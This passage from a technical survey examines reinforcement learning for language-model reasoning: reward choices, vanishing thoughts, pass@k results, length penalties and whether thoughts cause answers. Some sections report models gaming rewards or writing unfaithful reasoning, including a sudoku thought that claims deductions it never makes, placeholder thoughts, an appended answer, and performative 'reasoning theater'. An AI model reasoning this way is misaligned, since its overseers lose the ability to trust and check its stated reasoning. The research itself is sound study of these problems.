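| Log-probability | 43.3 | 34.7 | 2.21 |

When the model picks the most likely token each time, all the rewards work about equally well. Kwiatkowski and colleagues report that, with groups of 32, every probability-based variant beat the answer check. But in their tables, Qwen on DeepScaleR scored 37.9% with log-probability and 38.3% with the answer check. With only two runs per setting, differences this small could be due to chance.

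The methods differ far more in their effect on perplexity. Training Qwen on DeepScaleR with the answer check raised its perplexity from 13.1 to 34.9, while log-probability training lowered it to 1.8. The expected reward for success alone barely changes when the probability of the right answer drops from 0.01 to 0, but the log-probability falls without limit, so training on it teaches the model not to be confidently wrong.

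A model this cautious spreads probability over several plausible answers, so it samples a wrong one more often, which explains why log-probability training scores only 34.7% with random sampling.

In a separate comparison with groups of four, JEPO scored 3.5 to 6.2 points higher than plain log-probability under random sampling on all four combinations of model and dataset, but its perplexity after a single thought was worse on all four. Both results fit the example above, because JEPO tolerates an occasional bad thought. Kwiatkowski and colleagues still consider the extra complexity unjustified, since the two methods did about equally well when the model picked the most likely token.

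### Thoughts that disappear

No program can compute a success rate for long answers, so the comparison uses perplexity. The table gives Llama's results, with the length of the thought in tokens. The length includes the markers around the thought, so a length of 5 means there is no thought.

| Training | Proofs, perplexity | Proofs, thought length | Instructions, perplexity | Instructions, thought length |
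|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 474 | 3.85 | 134 |
| Imitation without thoughts | 3.04 | 5 | 2.56 | 5 |
| Probability | 3.62 | 470 | 4.84 | 59 |
| Average probability | 3.05 | 9 | 2.59 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 9 | 2.56 | 14 |
| JEPO | 3.04 | 34 | 2.57 | 15 |

The model learned nothing about proofs from the probability reward, as the 100-token example would suggest. The other rewards worked only as well as imitation, and the thoughts nearly disappeared. Qwen showed the same pattern, with its thoughts on proofs shrinking from 226 tokens to 5 under the log-probability reward. The remaining thoughts also had no visible effect on the predictions. Averaging over 32 thoughts instead of using one left Llama's log-probability score on proofs unchanged to four decimal places. On MATH, where the thoughts persisted, the same change improved the score from −0.79 to −0.68.

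Log-probability training also shortened thoughts on the mathematics problems at first, but they later lengthened again. Llama's thoughts on MATH ended at 299 tokens, close to their original 327, and Qwen's grew from 222 to 381. Training with the answer check or the plain probability did not cause this temporary shortening.

To find out what starts the decline, Kwiatkowski and colleagues had the untrained Llama model write 1,000 thoughts for each of 100 questions per dataset. Among thoughts for the same question, longer ones tended to give the reference a lower log-probability, on both MATH and NuminaProof. The untrained model also predicted the reference better directly after the question than after one of its own thoughts. Reinforcement learning therefore favours short thoughts at first. On MATH, the correlation between length and plain probability was slightly positive, which fits the absence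 of a dip with that reward.

This explains the start of the decline but not why thoughts recover only on short answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues say they have no complete explanation but discuss two possibilities. Long thoughts may take longer to train because credit assignment is harder, so short ones do better at first and long ones catch up later. But that wouldn't explain why only log-probability training causes a dip on mathematics, and it implies that forcing the model to keep its thoughts long should help. Alternatively, the model may do the necessary reasoning in its internal layers while writing a long answer, which it can't do when the answer is only a few tokens. They suggest testing this idea on datasets with answers of intermediate length.

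The penalty for inconsistency may contribute too, but it can't be the main cause, because thoughts also disappeared under the average-probability reward, which contains no logarithm, and under JEPO, which reduces the penalty.

### Remedies that failed

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried three ways to preserve the thoughts. In one, they strengthened the penalty for drifting from the original model. In another, they reduced the reward for each token by which a thought fell short of a minimum length, set between 100 and 500 tokens. Both kept the thoughts longer, but the log-probability of the reference answer got worse as the thoughts got longer.

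The third remedy was to get the model used to answering after a thought. The researchers had the original model write thoughts, then fine-tuned it to produce the reference answers after them, without training the thoughts. After reinforcement learning from this starting point, Llama's thoughts on proofs were about 100 to 200 tokens long. The model's perplexity still only matched that of imitation with the same amount of computation, so the thoughts no longer did harm but weren't yet useful.

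Thoughts had also disappeared in earlier work, for a different reason. Before settling on TRICE, Phan and colleagues tried a method in which a helper model saw the answer and proposed thoughts. The method weighted each thought by a product with one factor per token. Most factors were below 1, so short thoughts received more weight, and the thoughts sometimes shrank to nothing. When careful tuning prevented this, the helper learned to write an ordinary thought and add the right answer at the end, whether or not it followed from the thought.

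### Contrary results

Tang and colleagues had already reported a better outcome for long answers. They trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on mathematical proofs. At both sizes, models trained with JEPO predicted unseen proofs better than models trained with supervised fine-tuning for the same number of passes through the data. However, JEPO uses more computation per pass because it generates several thoughts per question. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that these runs lasted about ten times as long as their own, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. They accept that thoughts might help on proofs with enough training.

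Much of JEPO's gain depended on its imitation term. When Tang and colleagues removed it, the 70-billion-parameter model plateaued at a worse level. On MATH, by contrast, a small weight on this term worked best. They suggest that a thought about a short problem contains nearly the whole solution, while a thought about a proof only outlines it, so the model still has to learn to write the proof.

A more direct challenge comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*. They blame the disappearance of thoughts on rewards that easy tokens dominate, and they weight each token by how hard it was to predict without a thought:

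$$R(z)=\sum_{t=1}^{L}w_t\,q_t,\qquad w_t\propto-\log q_t^{\text{no thought}}$$

A token whose probability is 0.01 without a thought then counts 44 times as much as one whose probability is 0.9. The method also sets the reward to zero whenever a thought does worse than no thought, so a harmful long thought scores no lower than an empty one.

Wang and colleagues trained three base models on 200,000 general question-and-answer pairs. With Llama models, average-probability training quickly made thoughts short and repetitive, while the weighted reward kept them long and varied. The published averages over nine tests for Llama-3.1-8B are 56.2% with the weighted reward, 50.8% with the average probability, 49.0% with the log-probability and 46.0% with supervised fine-tuning. The nine individual scores give lower averages, 54.5% for the weighted reward and 43.3% for fine-tuning, but a similar gap.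 On the other two models, log-probability training did worse than fine-tuning, which counts against Kwiatkowski and colleagues' conclusion that it works in every setting.

However, Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured how well a model predicts long references, while Wang and colleagues mostly tested short answers that a program can check. Nearly half of the latter's total gain over fine-tuning comes from GSM8K, where the score rose from 29.0% to 76.0%. On IFEval, the instruction-following test, the score rose only from 58.3% to 59.0%. Even on the hardest tokens of the reference answers, the weighted rewards raised the probability by at most 15% over the fine-tuned model. Training on general text can therefore teach a model to reason about mathematics, but these results don't show that thoughts help much with the general text itself.

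Other methods also concentrate the reward on a few informative places. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) gives more weight to the reference tokens whose probability varies most between thoughts. *OPERA* (2026) rewards a step in which the model reconsiders its work if that step raises the log-probability of the reference. It ignores the size of the increase so that small fluctuations are harder to exploit. NOVER, described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ranks thoughts by the perplexity of the reference and gives a bonus for brevity only if the shorter thought also improves the prediction.

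Thoughts can disappear even when the answer is a single label. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) trained models with ordinary outcome rewards on subjective classification tasks and found that average output length fell sharply after about 70 steps. Guessing the label directly earned at least as much reward as reasoning first. A label has no room for reasoning, so the thoughts cannot have disappeared because the models were reasoning inside a long answer instead.

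## Why reward selects thinking, and when thinking stops paying

Reinforcement learning lengthened DeepSeek-R1-Zero's thoughts but nearly eliminated thoughts about long reference answers, although neither reward included thought length. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) ask more generally when an agent that learns only from reward will start to think. It is not obvious that such an agent ever would, because a thought earns no reward by itself and changes nothing outside the agent.

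### Thoughts as actions

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process. The agent takes an action in state $s$, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities of each reward and new state depend only on the current state and action. A reward that arrives $k$ steps later is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a little below 1. The value $v_\pi(s)$ is the expected total discounted reward when the agent starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$.

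A thought Markov decision process adds an internal thought state $\tau$ and a set of thought actions that change only $\tau$. At each turn, the policy selects either an ordinary action or a thought action based on both the environment state $s$ and $\tau$. A thought action earns no reward but uses up a turn, so every later reward is multiplied by $\gamma$. In a language model, answer tokens are the ordinary actions, tokens the grader ignores are the thought actions, and the thought written so far is $\tau$. Hanna and Corrado assume that rewards are never negative, since an agent could otherwise think merely to postpone a penalty.

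In this model, the best possible policy never thinks. If a policy takes $k$ thought actions before an ordinary one, and its value after those thoughts is $v$, then its value before them is only $\gamma^k v$. A policy that behaved the same way without the thoughts would have the higher value $v$.

But learning starts from a policy that is far from the best. Hanna and Corrado analyse policy iteration, an idealized form of reinforcement learning that works out the value of every action under the present policy, switches to the best action in each state, and repeats. An ordinary action $a$ is worth its reward plus the discounted value of the next state. A thought action that changes $\tau$ to $\tau'$ is worth $\gamma v_\pi(s,\tau')$. Policy iteration therefore switches to thinking only if

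$$\gamma\,v_\pi(s,\tau')>r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v_\pi(s',\tau)\big]\quad\text{for every ordinary action }a$$

The agent currently takes one of those ordinary actions, and its value is $v_\pi(s,\tau)$. So the thought must raise the value of the current policy by enough to make up for the lost turn. It does this by moving the agent into a thought state where the same policy already acts better.

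### The corridor and the grid

Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with a corridor of ten positions with a goal at the right end, $\gamma=0.9$ and two thought states. The initial policy always walks left in the first thought state and right in the second. After one round of policy iteration, an agent in the first thought state switches to the second and then walks right. After four rounds it walks straight to the goal from nearby positions and switches first only when it is further away, and after ten rounds it never thinks.

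The order follows from the discounting. If reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, then from three moves away, walking right is worth $0.9^2=0.81$ and switching first is worth $0.9^3\approx0.73$. But at the start, stepping right without switching is worth nothing, because the policy would turn back at the next position. Switching is the better action until policy iteration has corrected the next position, and these corrections spread outward from the goal.

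Language models may never reach the last stage. The corridor agent can store the right move for every position, but a network does a limited amount of computation per token, and some answers need more than that. Typical answer checks also don't discount the reward over time, so a right answer after 20,000 tokens gets the same reward as one after 200. Fast Quiet-STaR came closest, since its final model kept most of its gains without writing any thoughts.

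Policy iteration uses the known value of every action, while real training has to find good outputs by sampling. Let $p_0$ be the chance that the untrained agent succeeds without a thought, $p_1$ its chance after a useful thought, and $p_c$ the chance that it has that thought. Hanna and Corrado show that, for tasks with a single goal, thinking can make success easier to find if $p_c\,p_1>p_0$. For example, if a model solves a problem 1% of the time directly and 50% of the time after a useful thought that it writes one time in ten, that thought leads to success in 5% of attempts, five times the direct rate.

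To test this outside language, researchers built a 5 by 5 grid. The agent could move in four directions or output the letters A, B or C, which had no effect on the grid. The researchers first trained a network to imitate an agent that headed for the lower right corner after an A and the upper left corner after a B, switching between these goals at random. They then used REINFORCE to train the network on a new task, visiting the lower right corner and then the upper left.

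The pretrained agent that could output letters learned much faster than the others. It learned to write A, walk to the lower right, write B and walk to the upper left. A pretrained agent without the letters also began to learn, but slowly. It had found a substitute for the letters, since moving down two or three times in a row tended to make the network continue to the lower right corner. Agents without pretraining never learned the task, with or without letters. Thinking helped only because pretraining had taught the agent behaviors that the letters could trigger.

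### The addition test

Hanna and Corrado then tested whether thoughts trigger better behaviour in language models. They asked eleven models to add five four-digit numbers. In one condition, the models had to give the total immediately. In the other, the prompt also included the sums of the first two, first three and first four numbers. Every model improved when given these partial sums. Accuracy rose from 5.1% to 96.1% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.3% to 28.5% for Tulu-2-7B, which gained the least.

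The researchers supplied the partial sums, all of them correct, so the model had only one addition left to do. The test therefore shows that a good thought helps, but not that the model would write one. In the notation used for prompting, it measures $\pi_\theta(a\mid p,z)$ for a thought $z$ that the researchers chose. Reward can select a thought only if $\pi_\theta(z\mid p)$ is large enough for the model to write it sometimes. Hanna and Corrado did not then train the models on this task.

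When Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, text-davinci-002 wrote out its own working and did far better at arithmetic. The model could evidently already produce useful thoughts, and its answers were better after them. Reinforcement learning needs both of these conditions. It can therefore start by rewarding thoughts that a prompt can elicit, and training then makes them likely without the prompt.

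Reward can still select useful thoughts when prompting a model to think lowers its average score. Thinking at first made Llama-3-8B's responses worse, but Thought Preference Optimization had the model write a thought every time, so the reward only had to select the better thoughts among many poor ones. A model that is free to stop thinking may do so instead of learning to think better, as happened with long reference answers.

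### Success over many samples

If reward selects behaviour that the policy already contains, reinforcement learning may never teach a model to solve anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ samples is right. If a model solves a problem with probability $s$, the chance of at least one success is

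$$1-(1-s)^k$$

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a pass@1 of 2% but a pass@256 of 99%. Pass@1 measures how reliably the model succeeds, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring whether it can succeed at all.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad mathematics. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
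|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Pass@1 more than quadrupled on the training problems, while pass@256 fell slightly. On AIME 2024, another model trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, and its base model solved the same 19 and four more. In a sample of coding problems, a trained model solved 20 and its starting model solved 23. The trained model solved only one problem that its starting model did not.

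A model can guess the right answer if it gets enough attempts, so the researchers also read its thoughts. They took the 25 GSM8K problems that the base model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts, and found at least one sound thought for 24 of them. They conclude that this kind of training makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's thoughts, by contrast, raised its success rate at every number of samples they tried.

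Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose it raises the success rate on one problem from 10% to 90% and lowers it on another from 2% to 0%. Average pass@1 over the two problems rises from 6% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result on a small scale. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B correctly answered 29 GSM8K problems that it had previously got wrong when always picking the most likely token. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved all 29 within 64 samples and was right on 23.5% of single attempts. The study also found that sustained training modestly improves reasoning.

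### Sharpening without training

If training only makes likely outputs more likely, a sampling program should be able to do the same without changing the weights. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) built a program that aims to sample whole outputs in proportion to $\pi_\theta(y\mid p)^\alpha$, for example with $\alpha=4$, which widens the gap between probable and improbable outputs.

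Sharpening whole outputs differs from sharpening each token separately. Suppose one opening leads to a single solution with probability 0.40, and another leads to two solutions with probability 0.30 each. Token-by-token sharpening gives the openings weights of $0.4^4$ and $0.6^4$, so it picks the first only 16% of the time. Sharpening whole outputs gives them weights of $0.4^4$ and $0.3^4+0.3^4$, so it picks the first 61% of the time. The program approximates whole-output sharpening by choosing a random position in an output, rewriting everything after it, and using the probabilities to decide whether to keep the new version.

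Karan and Du report that their sampler nearly matches GRPO on MATH-500 and beats it on some tests outside mathematics, without GRPO's loss of variety. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster and does at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons.

In October 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues retested the original sampler on three base models and got less favourable results (*What RL Brings to Reasoning*). On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 71.1% with ordinary sampling, 73.5% with the sharpened distribution and 84.4% after GRPO. On AIME 2024, the scores were 10.0%, 9.6% and 23.1%. All methods had a limit of 8,192 tokens, and on AIME the sampler nearly doubled the share of outputs with no final answer, to 22.4%. The sampler might do better with a higher limit, but under these conditions sharpening explains only a small part of what training achieved.

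Zhang and colleagues looked for the rest by combining the two models. Both were given the same text at every position. When their most likely next tokens differed, the program used the trained model's token. Otherwise, it sampled from the base model. The table shows accuracy on 120 AIME problems.

| Method | Correct, % |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5 |
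| Base model, with "Alright" as the first word | 13.2 |
| The same, plus the base model's likeliest token wherever the two disagree | 14.7 |
| The trained model's token wherever the two disagree | 18.4 |
| Trained model | 19.3 |

The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, and these recovered 90% of the improvement. A single opening word recovered a third, much as the letter A set off a whole walk in the grid. But most of the benefit came from later choices, and the rule for "Wait" shows that words the trained model often uses have to come at the right moment to help. Most of the replacements that Zhang and colleagues examined were ordinary changes of wording.

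With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%, so the trained model no longer had an advantage, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. The combination solved 67.5%. Its lead over the base model could be due to chance, but its lead over the trained model was statistically significant. A trained model's pass@256 can therefore understate how useful its choices are.

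### Longer training and new problems

Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that their training runs were too short. According to the summary in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), *ProRL* (2025) argues that prolonged training can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling.

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) tested a successor, ProRL v2, along with 19 other released models, all trained from models that already wrote long thoughts. Yang drew eight samples per problem and split each change in accuracy into three parts. "Finishing" is the part due to answering before the token limit. "Reliability" is the part due to being right more often once finished. "Reach" comes from problems where the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the reverse cases.

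On physics problems, at the token limits used in training, the average gains were 1.7 points from finishing, 2.6 from reliability and 0.3 from reach. The gain from reach was no more than 2.1 points on any of four problem sets. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. After the starting model got more attempts and someone read the answers, only five still counted as new.

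ProRL v2 accounted for two of those five after 3,000 training steps. Its reach rises to 6.7 points if problems that the starting model never solved but sometimes failed to finish also count as new. Under that broader definition, reach stays below 2 points for nearly all the other models. This is limited support for the claim about long training, but the number of training steps did not predict reach across the models.

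A falling pass@256 could also hide new abilities. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a problem solved once in eight rollouts already has an estimated pass@256 of almost exactly 1. Further training on it cannot raise pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model writes most. They tracked problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable early in training. Pass@256 still fell because the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems. Some of the apparent gains may be luck, since a model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem would fail all 256 attempts 60% of the time.

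Chen and colleagues also trained a model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. GRPO gets no training signal from such groups, so they used a reward of −1 for each failure and no baseline, which makes every sampled mistake less likely. On difficult tests, pass@256 rose above the base model's. A refined version of the method raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30, while GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. The refined method's pass@1 was 9.9%, slightly below GRPO's 10.8%.

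### Building solutions from smaller parts

The clearest evidence for new strategies comes from an artificial language whose rules the researchers know completely. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small network on single rewriting steps, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". They then used GRPO to teach it to reduce long strings to one symbol, rewarding it for the right final symbol. The output limit of 256 tokens was too short to spell out every step on harder problems, so the network could solve them only by merging steps, for example by replacing "bae" directly with "a".

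The network hadn't been trained on merged steps as actions. Before GRPO, it solved 17.5% of 80 test problems with 1,024 attempts at each, and none at the two hardest levels. After GRPO, it solved some of the hardest problems within 16 attempts. Imitating successful rollouts, as STaR does, brought faster improvement at first but then stalled. The researchers attribute the stall to copying invalid steps along with useful ones.

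In a repeat of the experiment, Qwen3-4B had to simplify logic circuits. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved problems above the limit even in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, within 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty. It also correctly applied one kind of merged step that training had never required on 7 of 9 circuits.

These results are more compatible with Yang's than they seem. The problems were hard because the known solution was too long, so Yang's method would probably count much of the gain as finishing. The models created a shorter way to do something they could already do in small steps.

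Other controlled experiments also show that a model needs the component skills before reinforcement learning can build on them. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), a model trained to combine numbers to reach a target mastered patterns such as A/B + C, although the researchers had removed every training puzzle that needed them. The base model could already write these patterns but very rarely applied them to the right puzzle. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning produced new combinations only in models that had already learned the separate skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had learned only one of two strategies stalled on the problems that needed the other.

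Much of the dispute is about whether "existing" refers to whole solutions or to their parts. Suppose a solution needs three unusual steps, and the model takes each one only 1% of the time when it is needed. The model then has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the whole solution, and 1,024 samples would include it about 0.1% of the time. If easier problems need only one of the steps, training on them might raise the probability of each step to 50%. The whole solution would then have a probability of 12.5%, and 16 samples would include it 88% of the time. Reward would have selected only steps that the model already took, but the model could now solve a problem that was practically out of reach. In typical mathematics training, however, the measured gains come mostly from greater reliability.

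### The value of another step

If a right answer earns 1 however long it takes, any thought that raises the chance of success is worth writing, and a useless one costs nothing. An older theory sets a price. In 1991, Russell and Wefald defined the value of a computation as the improvement it is expected to bring to a decision, minus its cost. In a simplified form that looks one computation ahead,

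$$\mathrm{VOC}(c,b)=\mathbb{E}_{b'}\Big[\max_a U(a\mid b')\Big]-\max_a U(a\mid b)-\mathrm{cost}(c)$$

Here $b$ is what the agent believes now, $b'$ is what it will believe after computation $c$, and $U$ is the expected usefulness of an action. The agent should choose the computation with the highest value, and act once no computation has a positive value. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies this idea to language models, where a computation can be a step in the model's reasoning.

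Developers can put a price on tokens by subtracting a length penalty from the reward:

$$R=R_{\text{accuracy}}-\lambda\,|z|$$

where $|z|$ is the length of the thought in tokens. Suppose $\lambda=0.0001$, so that 500 tokens cost 0.05, and that a model's chance of success on some problem grows with its thought as follows.

| Tokens written | Chance of a right answer if the model stops here | Gain from the last 500 tokens | Gain minus cost |
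|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | – | – |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.30 | +0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.20 | +0.15 |
| 1,500 | 0.80 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
| 2,000 | 0.84 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| 2,500 | 0.85 | 0.01 | −0.04 |

The model should stop after 1,500 tokens, with an expected reward of $0.80-0.15=0.65$. Another 500 tokens would raise its accuracy to 0.84 but lower the expected reward to 0.64. If the penalty per token were halved, it should go on to 2,000. Hanna and Corrado's discount factor leads to the same kind of rule. If each 500 tokens multiply later rewards by 0.95, continuing to 2,000 tokens is worth $0.95\times0.84=0.798$, just less than the 0.80 from answering at 1,500.

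Looking only one step ahead can make a model stop too soon. Suppose the tokens from 1,500 to 2,000 only set up an equation and leave the chance of a correct answer at 0.80, while the next 500 solve it and raise the chance to 0.95. With a penalty of 0.05 per 500 tokens, the first step alone has a value of −0.05, but the two together have a value of 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05. *Learning to select computations* (2017) therefore defines the value of a computation assuming the agent computes optimally afterward. Reinforcement learning accounts for these later benefits automatically because it scores the whole rollout.

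But training finds the stopping point only roughly, because the rewards for 1,500 and 2,000 tokens differ by just 0.01. Reducing the random error in the comparison to that size would take about 3,000 rollouts of each length.

GRPO can also distort the effect of the length penalty. Suppose all four rollouts for an easy question are right, with thoughts of 800, 1,000, 1,000 and 1,200 tokens. The rewards are 0.92, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.88, and after division by the standard deviation the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. They would be the same if $\lambda$ were ten times smaller. If all four answers are wrong, the rollout with the shortest thought gets +1.41, which could teach the model to give up early on hard problems. A developer can avoid this by penalizing length only when the answer is right.

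Some training recipes from 2025 penalize only very long thoughts. According to Yang, DeepMath is trained with a limit of 24,000 tokens and a length penalty that starts at 20,000. Yang also cites work by Fatemi and colleagues in which a second stage of reinforcement learning shortened thoughts without reducing accuracy.

Even a plain token limit penalizes long thoughts, because a thought that is still unfinished at the limit gets no reward. Thoughts that finish within the limit aren't penalized for length. In Yang's comparison, ProRL v2 trained with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and learned to keep its thoughts within it, while models that trained with long limits often wrote longer thoughts than before. At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, whether models finished their thoughts accounted for 82% of the changes in accuracy. Giving the starting models more tokens closed most of that gap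 without any training. Tests with a tight limit can also make a trained model look worse than it is. QuestA and two Polaris models scored below their starting models on physics with about 16,000 tokens, but not with the longer limits they had trained with.

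## Whether rewarded thoughts produce the answer

A model may score higher after it learns to think before answering, even if its thoughts contribute nothing to the gain. The update that rewards a thought also trains the answer tokens, so the model can get better at answering directly from the question, without using the thought.

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured whether a model's answer depends on its thought and whether a reader could work out the answer from the thought alone.

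### Causal importance and sufficiency

To measure causal importance, a program cuts the thought short after $k$ of its $T$ tokens and makes the model answer at once. Let $P_k$ be the probability the model then gives to the answer it chose after the whole thought, and $P_T$ the probability after the whole thought. The score averages the difference between the two over all cutting points:

$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(P_k,P_T)$$

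JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which for two yes-or-no probabilities $u$ and $v$ is

$$\mathrm{JS}(u,v)=H\Big(\frac{u+v}{2}\Big)-\frac{H(u)+H(v)}{2},\qquad H(u)=-u\log u-(1-u)\log(1-u)$$

With base-2 logarithms it runs from 0 for equal probabilities to 1 for certain opposites.

Suppose a model adds the primes below 20 in four lines and answers 77, and the program cuts the reasoning only at the ends of lines. The probability of 77 is 0.1 after each of the first two lines, 0.5 after the third and 0.9 at the end. The divergences are 0.53, 0.53, 0.15 and 0, and the score is 0.30. If 77 had been the likely answer all along, with a probability of 0.85 after each of the first three lines, the score would be about 0.003.

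Averaging also makes the score depend on where the useful step comes in the thought. If the first tenth of a thought raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 and the rest is padding, only a tenth of the cuts show a difference. The score is then about 0.05, even though the answer depended on the thought.

Sufficiency (SR) requires a second model, in these experiments GPT-4o mini. A program deletes the answer from the thought, leaving $z'$. The second model follows $z'$ to an answer $\hat a$, once with the question in view and once without:

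$$\mathrm{SR}=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }\hat a(p,z')=\hat a(z')\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A thought that lists the eight primes and includes the instruction to add them scores 1 if the reader reaches 77 both times. A thought that contains only a plan to find the primes and add them scores 0 if the reader can't reach 77 without the question. Yu and colleagues call the test permissive because a capable reader can fill in missing steps.

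### Forty puzzle tasks

The researchers chose 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles whose answers a program can check. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 20,000 examples of each, using GRPO and thoughts of up to 1,024 tokens. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1.

Gains in accuracy correlated with gains in sufficiency (0.57) but not significantly with gains in causal importance (0.17). Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Tasks that started with low scores seldom recovered, as one would expect if reward can only strengthen thoughts the model already writes.

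Only some of the thoughts contained steps toward the answer. In geometry, the trained model wrote out slopes, line equations and the point where the lines met. For a small sudoku, it wrote that it would deduce the missing numbers from the rules, then gave its answer without deducing any. Llama-3.2-3B's thought for futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs, ended up as "reasoning process here", the placeholder in the prompt.

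### Training without thoughts

Yu and colleagues then trained a second set of models on the same tasks with the same settings, but opened the answer section right after the question so that these models had to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the thinking models finished 5.3 points behind the direct ones on average, while on the other tasks they finished 18 points ahead.

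This control tests whether thoughts helped a model learn, which cutting them short cannot do. Thoughts might help during training even if they do nothing in the finished model, as Fast Quiet-STaR's apparently did. But on the tasks where thoughts did nothing in the finished model, the models learned at least as much without them.

The control works only if it prevents thinking. When Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with thinking switched off, the reasoning moved into the visible response. In 94% of comparisons, the original model rated the trained model's responses as more like thinking than its own earlier direct responses. Opening the answer section immediately leaves less room for this shift.

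*Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement training without explicit thoughts can beat training with them on image classification, especially in smaller models.

### Harder problems and larger models

Models may not need thoughts to solve short puzzles. When Yu and colleagues trained on the hardest level of MATH problems instead, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

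Even there, a thought that scores well can be wrong. One problem asks for the area where $y\ge|x|$ and $y\le3-|x|$. The region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), and its area is 4.5. The researchers present the trained model's thought as clearer and more detailed than before, but it describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5). The triangle's area also happens to be 4.5, so the answer earned the full reward, and neither measure would detect the mistake.

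The main experiments used small models, and model size affected the results somewhat. At 1.5 billion parameters, most tasks ended with low scores on both sufficiency and causal importance. At 7 billion, more tasks ended with high sufficiency, though some still had causal importance near zero.

Much larger models also write idle thoughts. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They tried three ways to predict each model's final answer from part of its thought: forcing the model to answer early, training a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity), and asking another model whether the text so far had settled on an answer.

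On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, forced answers and probes were accurate almost from the start, long before the text showed which answer was coming. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance. They improved at nearly the same rate for R1, but for GPT-OSS, forced answers and probes were still ahead of the text, though by less than on MMLU. Stopping once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

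Model size has opposing effects, because a larger model knows more answers without having to work them out. The difficulty of the question for the model seems to matter more than size alone. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by removing late reasoning steps. These steps were padding on tasks where the model had settled on its answer early, but real computation on tasks where it was still working out the answer.

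### Making the answer depend on the thought

Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. For eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, they collected worked solutions from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They fine-tuned Qwen on the thoughts without the answers, and then ran the usual reinforcement training. The table gives approximate final scores.

| Thoughts imitated first | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
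|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.50 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

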